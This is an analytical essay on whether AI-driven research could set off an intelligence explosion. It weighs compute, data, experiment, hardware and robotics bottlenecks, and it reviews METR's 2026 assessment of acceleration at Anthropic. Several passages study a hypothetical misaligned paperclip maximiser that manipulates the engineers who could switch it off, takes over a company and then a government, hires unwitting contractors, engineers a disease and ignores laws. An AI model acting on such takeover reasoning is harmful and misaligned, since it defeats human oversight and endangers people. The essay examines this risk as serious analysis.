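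If the baseline estimate is right, AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and an explosion needs only the conditions in the growth equation to hold. If the other estimate is right, the fixed stock of chips limits how far research effort can grow. Progress could then keep accelerating only if software became so much easier to improve as it advanced that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

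The data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. This is especially a problem for the near-frontier estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The baseline estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. The lower figure would make the inputs mild complements.

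Compute could also prevent an explosion without imposing a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves labour with one-third of the influence on output. If only labour grows, the returns ratio (the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of research) also falls to a third of its value. This lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, below the 1 that an explosion requires.

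### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

That calculation holds compute fixed. Davidson's most direct reply to the objection is that research needs experiments, and each experiment needs less compute as algorithms improve. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many experimental models of a given ability. If the number of experiments grew as fast as the number of AI researchers, the penalty that Ho and Whitfill calculate would disappear.

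The reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen significantly over ten years. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over that time. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, because at that level no amount of hiring could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of, say, 0.8, because companies were hiring rapidly and the extra staff could have compensated for a milder bottleneck.

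Better researchers would also waste less compute, because they could design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Chan and colleagues add that developers could move towards approaches that rely less on compute, and that some algorithmic progress requires no experiments.

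History offers some support for these replies. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with at most eight Nvidia H100 chips, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter required almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

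For the remaining innovations, however, compute per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced the innovations, so his figures omit most failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also gave every innovation equal weight, which matters a lot if a few of them produced most of the gains.

### Past gains that depended on growing compute

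An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced modern components in small models with older ones and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute, and all of them together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

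Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale: an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives even an early transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

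These results weaken the case for an explosion on fixed hardware. Estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may overstate software's contribution by including gains that only rising compute made possible. If so, returns with a fixed stock of chips would be lower. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so AI ability would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing.

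A fixed stock of chips can still be very large, though. By the same extrapolation, a developer using LSTMs in 2023 could have made its training hundreds of times more efficient by adopting the transformer, without buying more chips. Scale-dependent progress could therefore continue for a while on fixed hardware if comparable discoveries remain to be made at today's scale. The figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a very long way from models with fewer than 30 million numerical settings. Their study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important.

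Researchers would also have to recognise such discoveries without testing every idea at full scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, cites multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that did little for the small models used to test it in 2019 but became important as models grew. He attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain to advances that are useful only with a lot of compute. He replies to Davidson that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of H100s, which would have been enormous a few years earlier.

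The transformer is an awkward case for Josephson. It accounts for most of the gains he and Gundlach's team describe, yet Barnett records that its inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. Even at that small scale, they could see that the design was promising, though its full value appeared only later. Small experiments can therefore reveal at least some of the most important ideas, but they would miss any idea that looks useless or harmful until somebody tries it on a large model.

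Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A company with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as some academic laboratories do. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers partial evidence. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used 30.8 million on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most effective methods also work best at scale. DeepSeek therefore still needed a lot of compute.

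### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate the elasticity of substitution by measuring the feedback loop as a whole. More efficient algorithms raise an AI's ability, greater ability makes research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it rises by 1 per cent, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

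return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

A shortage of chips for experiments would weaken the middle link, because improvements in AI capability would then add less to research. If anyone could measure that link accurately, the measurement would already include the effect of the shortage.

The calculation uses a value of 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The last link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Tripling the training compute has coincided with a rise of about 7 points, and the calculation assumes that tripling efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must at least triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research productivity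 by roughly 15 per cent, and one point is the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Their starting point is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

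Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and both numbers could easily be wrong. The fourfold gain is the staff's own impression and very probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would bring the estimate down to about 4 per cent. Research also does not speed up as much as the engineers do, because it depends on more than people's work.

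However, the estimate is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising, so their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is no more certain. It assumes that efficiency triples every year, but published estimates differ widely. With everything else unchanged, the threshold is about 18 per cent if efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and about 7 per cent if it rises 10-fold. An actual response of 9 per cent would exceed the lower figure. Companies also do not publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute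 used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate of research effort based on earlier years may already be out of date. On this evidence, the loop is more likely below the threshold than above it, but not by a reassuring margin.

### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Even a loop above the threshold may not stay there. AI will probably help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with those that need large training runs to judge, such as a new network design. The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose AI keeps doubling the efficiency of one of the two processes in the earlier example, which use equal amounts of compute. The first doubling makes the two together a third more efficient, the second adds a fifth and the third only a ninth. This would look like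 a sudden acceleration that faded within a few steps.

Even if the loop kept going, it might improve only the narrow abilities it depends on. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and more training compute might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms too. Practical skills with little training data could lag far behind. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. In their account, it could still broaden if a system optimising only for benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. That could quickly make AI better at almost everything. For the paperclip scenario, such a discovery would matter more than faster training runs.

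An experiment by METR (2026) suggests that the AI agents of mid-2026 still ran out of good ideas quickly. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. METR estimates that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each further 1 per cent improvement. It then measured the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent working alone, which ranged from $0 to about $3,000 across the models tested. The better agents found real improvements cheaply at first, but then their progress levelled off.

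Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, but the agents had continuous use of a bank of H100s and probably used it wastefully. METR expects that a more economical set-up would have lowered the cost without doing much to raise the best result. On this task, then, a lack of ideas limited the agents more than a lack of computing power. This limit is easing with newer models, however. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be statistical noise, while those by the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were real.

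Human judgement about what to try could therefore be a separate bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in standard models, enough first-year computer science students could replace any star researcher. In his model, an explosion requires AI labour to grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the share of research that only people can do to shrink fast enough. He expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1.

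His central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for the growth of AI labour and 3.45 for the shrinking human share. The second figure relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of that length would automate about 60 per cent of the work people still do. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases. In just 7 per cent, the only obstacle was that the human share shrank too slowly.

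Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. He also leaves the scarcity of compute for experiments out of his model, and including it could only make an explosion harder. His result on human work depends on the assumption that the tasks people still do better are longer versions of what AI already does. That may be wrong for research judgement, since an expert can decide in an afternoon which idea deserves a month of a company's chips.

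AI is also getting better at making research decisions. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Better decisions would ease the shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments for each discovery.

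## Which limits of hardware, data and the physical world slow AI down?

Better research decisions get more out of existing chips, but the stock of chips grows only as fast as people can build chip factories and power stations. AI also needs data that nobody has collected yet, and some experiments can go no faster than cells grow. A paperclip maximiser would eventually have to take over mining, building and transport as well. Some of these limits should ease by about 2030, and others never will. A few would hold back a well-behaved AI more than a dangerous one.

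### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even if a developer only tripled its compute each year, and each dollar bought 50 per cent more compute than the year before, its spending would have to double annually. A budget of $100 billion would reach $3.2 trillion after five years, roughly a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. Spending can't keep doubling for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, even if no component is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute.

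Memory is also in short supply in late 2026. A model's numerical settings have to sit in memory close to the processor while it runs, and at one byte each, a trillion settings fill a terabyte. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip, according to the latest forecast from the market research firm IDC, reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Phone makers have suffered most. Smartphone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026 because of the cost of memory, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

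So far, AI companies have got much of their memory by outbidding other buyers. They can't do that for much longer, because buyers who already have half of the supply can at most double their share by taking the rest. After that, growth has to come from new factories. IDC expects supply to stay limited through 2027 and to improve only in the second half of 2028, while Gangwar cites industry sources who say 2029 or 2030. New capacity will probably go to AI and servers first, so the shortage may ease for AI companies before it eases for phone buyers.

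Making more processors involves a similar delay. A new chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, and each batch of chips then spends months in production. AI can help design chips and can write software that gets more out of existing ones, but it can do much less to speed up pouring concrete and installing machines.

The scarcest input varies by country. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7 per cent of the American site's computing capacity. China has abundant energy, but this has not made up for its lack of chips. Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use electricity less efficiently. Where developers can buy chips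 more easily, connecting to the electricity grid can become the slowest part of a project. A company can avoid some of the wait by generating its own power on site, usually at a higher cost.

These limits slow the growth of compute without reducing existing compute. A developer that could run millions of AI systems as researchers on today's chips could still do so if chip production stopped tomorrow. Hardware shortages are therefore better evidence against a long period of accelerating growth than against a dangerous AI appearing on existing machines.

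### What can replace human writing?

Language models learned most of their general knowledge from text that people wrote, and people write new text slowly. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued.

Cunningham and colleagues report disagreement about how much a lack of high-quality data will slow progress. Several economists and AI researchers think it could hold back further gains in ability. Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", which means better methods have the same effect as more data. If a model trained with a new method learns as much from one page as it would have learned from two with the old method, the effect is the same as doubling the training data. On that view, data need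 not become a bottleneck as long as methods keep improving. The argument is more convincing for knowledge that is somewhere in the training data than for knowledge that nobody has written down.

Developers can also make their own material for reinforcement learning in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. The supply of human text is no longer the limit in these fields, because developers can keep creating new problems as long as they have the compute to generate and mark them. AI has progressed fastest in these same fields.

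Much of what the paperclip scenario requires can't be checked automatically. A computer can't score a plan for winning an election or running a mining company without knowing how the plan would turn out. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania, a political writer who describes himself as a complete novice on AI, contrasts this with chess, which a program can master by playing against itself because the simulation and the game are the same thing. He argues that an AI would already have to control the world to simulate taking it over as faithfully.

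Pilots learn a great deal from flight simulators, but someone had to test those simulators against real flights. If a real-world task takes a year to show results, each round of training on it also takes a year. A developer could run a thousand attempts in parallel but would still wait a year for the first result. AI could shorten the wait by learning from early signs of success, if it can find signs that reliably predict the final result.

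### Facts that have to be measured

A more basic limit is that some facts are not in any data. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) used the title word for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking about them smartly enough. Kelly, a technology writer, was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins. It then emails orders to laboratories and has the ingredients for self-assembling machines two days later. Kelly thought such an AI might well exist by 2045, but that "not much" would happen the day after it appeared.

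His reason was that experiments take calendar time. Reading alone would not reveal how the human body works, because the existing literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they simulate, but researchers have to test them against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

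Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in *That Alien Message*, a story also from 2008. In the story, people as able as Einstein are common. The stars start to flicker in a code, sending humanity about half a megabyte of data, with more every ten years. After three messages, people have largely worked out the physics of the universe the signals come from. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

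Yudkowsky relies on the theoretical limit that one bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore pick out one possibility from about a million, and half a megabyte contains more than four million bits. Human scientists learn far less from their data than this limit allows. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

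The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, considers the claim about the apple wrong or at least misleading. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions for a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion, and a webcam picture is only a thousand or so pixels across, so the frames can't show which theory is right. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. But it would still need more evidence to know whether general relativity was true. Similarly, a superior mind might think of the correct cause of ageing from published papers, along with fifty other possible causes that fit the data equally well, and somebody would then have to do an experiment to tell them apart.

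The humans in the story turn out to be living in a simulation, and they trick its makers into letting them out. Their escape depends on speed. It takes three of the makers' days, which last half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. They also learn most of the outside world's physics from experiments the makers had already done. Both details weaken the story as a reply to Kelly, because it shows how much an extremely fast mind could do with other people's measurements, but not what it could do if nobody had made the measurement it needed.

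Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects both extremes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way a field can reach a point where more intelligence adds little. He lists five things that can hold back an intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and other people
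- missing data
- complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead
- human constraints such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

The length of each experiment sets a minimum time for any project that needs several experiments in sequence. Suppose a treatment takes 12 rounds of animal tests, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. The project takes six years even if the analysis between rounds takes no time. An AI that designed better experiments might need only four rounds, which would take two years. It could also test a hundred treatments at once, but it could not finish in a month unless it found a substitute for the animals. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to the number of rounds a project needs, and Kelly's to how long each round lasts.

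Amodei thinks AI might find such substitutes. It could develop tests on cells in a dish to replace tests on live animals, or build new instruments to collect the missing data. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first and then to get around most obstacles other than physical laws. He guesses that millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one year.

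He supports the tenfold speed-up by arguing that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for about 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. These examples suggest that biology has lacked good ideas as well as experiments, but they are weaker evidence for a sustained tenfold speed-up, because the overlooked discoveries might run out.

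Amodei's fourth limit, human rules, would slow a paperclip maximiser less than the beneficial AI he describes. He assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm people, and he notes that without this assumption the subject becomes AI risk. A maximiser would skip clinical trials and planning permission wherever it could get away with it, so rules would slow it only as far as people could enforce them.

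### Two discoveries of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The proof has passed a computer check, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. One agent working round the clock would have needed about a hundred years to put in the same number of hours. The agents could finish in four days because the problem required only computation. They did not have to observe any actual fluid, and a computer could check each step.

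In the same month, Anthropic said that about 950 of its agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that nobody yet knew what the system does. Credit for this finding is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said a team there had made essentially the same finding and shared its unpublished work with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying.

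The agents could search so quickly because biologists had spent decades sequencing DNA and storing the results. Finding out what an enzyme does usually means making and observing it in a laboratory. The discovery therefore had one stage that more agents could speed up and another that depended on laboratories, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof had only the first kind. The case doesn't prove that the laboratory work will be slow, because a few weeks without an answer is not long in biology.

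A survey suggests this is happening more widely. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog does not mean slower science. Someone with twenty untested ideas can choose a better one to test than someone with two. But each extra idea helps less if the number of tests stays the same.

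### Would more intelligence win in politics and war?

Laboratory delays would not protect anyone from an AI that could take power with existing technology. Hanania doubts that intelligence alone would be enough to do this. He thinks extra intelligence stops helping when a problem is very easy or very hard. A genius is no better than an ordinary adult at multiplying five by five, and would not be much better than a merely clever person at bringing democracy to China or predicting the size of the world economy in 2250. Hanania counts taking over the world among the very hard problems.

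One reason is that the number of interactions in a society grows faster than the number of people. Three people form 3 pairs, six form 15, and sixty form 1,770. An AI with a model of society would also have to test it, and the only full test is to try the plan. It could instead proceed in steps, first manipulating the engineers who might switch it off, then gaining control of their company, then a government. But Hanania expects each step to be harder than the last, and the delay gives people time to respond and to build other AI systems that oppose it. A maximiser that understood all this might settle for making its company more efficient. Hanania says he has low confidence in this argument.

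The argument works best against a long plan in which every stage must succeed. If such a plan had ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it would have an 11 per cent chance of succeeding overall. This resembles the off-switch calculation, in which the AI leaves the switch alone if its chance of success is too low.

This argument works less well against an AI that adapts. People have seized control of countries without being able to predict the economy or model their societies accurately. They needed only to do better than opponents who couldn't predict much either, and a small advantage in judgement or speed can be decisive. An AI might also avoid persuasion altogether. One of Hanania's readers objected that it could take control by force using new technology, for example by engineering a disease. The AI would still face the problem of experiments, because it would need to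 develop the weapon and know that it worked, but it wouldn't need anything like a complete model of human society.

Diminishing returns therefore make a quick and certain victory for an AI less likely, but we can't infer from them how capable it would have to be to win. That depends partly on how much of the physical world it could control.

### Hands, factories and robots

An AI could start by using people to do physical work. In the short story *That Alien Message*, the captives pay an unsuspecting outsider to mix vials that arrive in the post. A real system could use more ordinary means. The powerful AI that Amodei describes has no body, but it can order materials, instruct people, and operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. An AI with money could hire contractors who never learned who their client was, and do serious harm without waiting for new factories.

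Displacing humanity is a much larger task. Chips wear out, power stations need fuel and repairs, and both depend on mines and transport. An AI that killed or lost its human workers before it could replace them would soon lose the machines it ran on. A paperclip maximiser that planned for the long term would therefore have a reason to keep people alive and cooperative until it had enough robots. The final stage of Bostrom's story can't begin until there is a large workforce of machines, though people could lose control well before then.

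That workforce barely exists. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Other types of robot were far more common, including about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners.

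In a study published by Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant could be converted in six to ten months. Most robot parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gear mechanisms that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a humanoid needs six, so even if all of them went into humanoids, production would be limited to about 500,000 robots a year.

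Suppliers could expand, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold during the Second World War, which gives some support for rapid growth. But the country's synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, despite wartime urgency and huge government funding.

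Ten million humanoids would still be a small workforce. If each worked round the clock, doing the hours of four people, they would replace about 40 million workers, or a little over 1 per cent of the world's total. Nobody knows how many workers an AI would need to keep a minimal set of mines, power stations and chip factories going. The AI could need far fewer than the present workforce, since most people's jobs serve other people, but some of its workers would need very specialised skills.

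These forecasts could be too low, because they leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary people manage the expansion. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked round the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. That would be a powerful incentive to make more robots, but it doesn't mean that their number could double every six weeks, because a reducer factory can't be built that quickly, however much money is spent on it.

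Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* uses Wright's law, the observation that costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, to estimate how quickly such growth could accelerate. It concludes that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If there were ten million robots and the first doubling took a year, a thousandfold increase would bring them to ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth. That would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling of the robots, and seven and a half years if it doubled only after every fifth.

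One reader of the essay suggested that a superintelligence would learn more than people do from each robot it built, so costs would fall sooner. That seems right, but the gain might come only once. If it learned ten times as much per robot, it would reach a given growth rate with a tenth as many robots, which is just over three fewer doublings of the number built. Another reader argued that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves as quickly as the essay allows, because each copy takes a certain amount of energy. Ord's result about generation times also applies here. Growth stops accelerating once the time needed to build a new generation of factories can't get any shorter, however clever the management.

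An industrial explosion could therefore change the world within a decade of starting, but it can start only when robots can do almost all the work of making more robots. On Denain and Rivière's figures, robots will still be scarce in 2030. For most of the near term, an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into paperclips would have to rely on human workers, though they might not need to know the purpose of their work.

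The durations below are rough judgements from the evidence above, except for the dates for memory, which come from the forecasts that Gangwar reports.

| Limit | What it slows | Likely duration | Can AI loosen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Growth in AI hardware, and phone and computer sales | Until late 2028, perhaps 2030 | A little, through software that needs less memory |
| Processors and chip factories | Larger models and more copies of them | Two years or more for each new factory | Partly, through better chip designs and more efficient software |
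| Electricity and capital | New data centres | Months to years for each site; spending can't keep doubling for long | Partly, through efficiency and revenue |
| Human-written text | Learning by imitating people | Permanent, but less important each year | Yes, where a computer can check the answers |
| Feedback on long tasks | Management, strategy and research judgement | As long as the tasks themselves | Partly, through simulations and early signs of success |
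| Experiments on matter and living things | Medicine, materials and new weapons | Days to years for each round | Yes, by needing fewer rounds and running more in parallel |
| Human laws and institutions | Clinical trials, construction and takeover plans | As long as people can enforce them | Yes, and a misaligned AI might ignore them |
| Unpredictable systems | Long-range forecasts and elaborate political plans | Permanent for truly chaotic systems | Only slightly, though it may need only to outdo its opponents |
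| Robots and their factories | Replacing human workers | Into the 2030s | Yes, especially once robots can build robots |
| Laws of physics | Everything, in the end | Permanent | No |

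## What do measurements of AI progress in 2026 show?

AI progress sped up in 2026 despite shortages of chips, data and robots. At Anthropic, where METR had unusual access, performance on well-specified tasks has improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Whether this is the beginning of a runaway depends largely on what caused the speedup, and Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence secret.

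### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list, which includes measurements from separate stages of training and forecasts for a future model. They saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released but, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

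Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the debate.

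There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, kept control of its conclusions, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. But Anthropic could refuse requests for data, and midway through the work the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

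### How firm is the doubling?

The published part of the case relies on scores from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025. The figures that Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report show that the result depends heavily on the method.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
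| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, which also uses the redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The widest range of estimates for acceleration comes from different assumptions about how difficulty varies across test questions. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 40 to 50 per cent in one year and from 50 to 70 per cent in the next. If the questions get harder in even steps, the rate of progress has doubled. But if the questions in the upper part of the test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability could have added all 20 points, and progress may not have sped up at all. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lowest estimates show hardly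 any acceleration.

One unusually good model can also look like a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz accepts that, based on released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. The unreleased models make this less likely because they continue the steeper trend. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster.

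Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for a full doubling depends a lot on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Press reports left out most of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

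### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Faster AI progress is evidence of recursive self-improvement only if AI is causing the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls that judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

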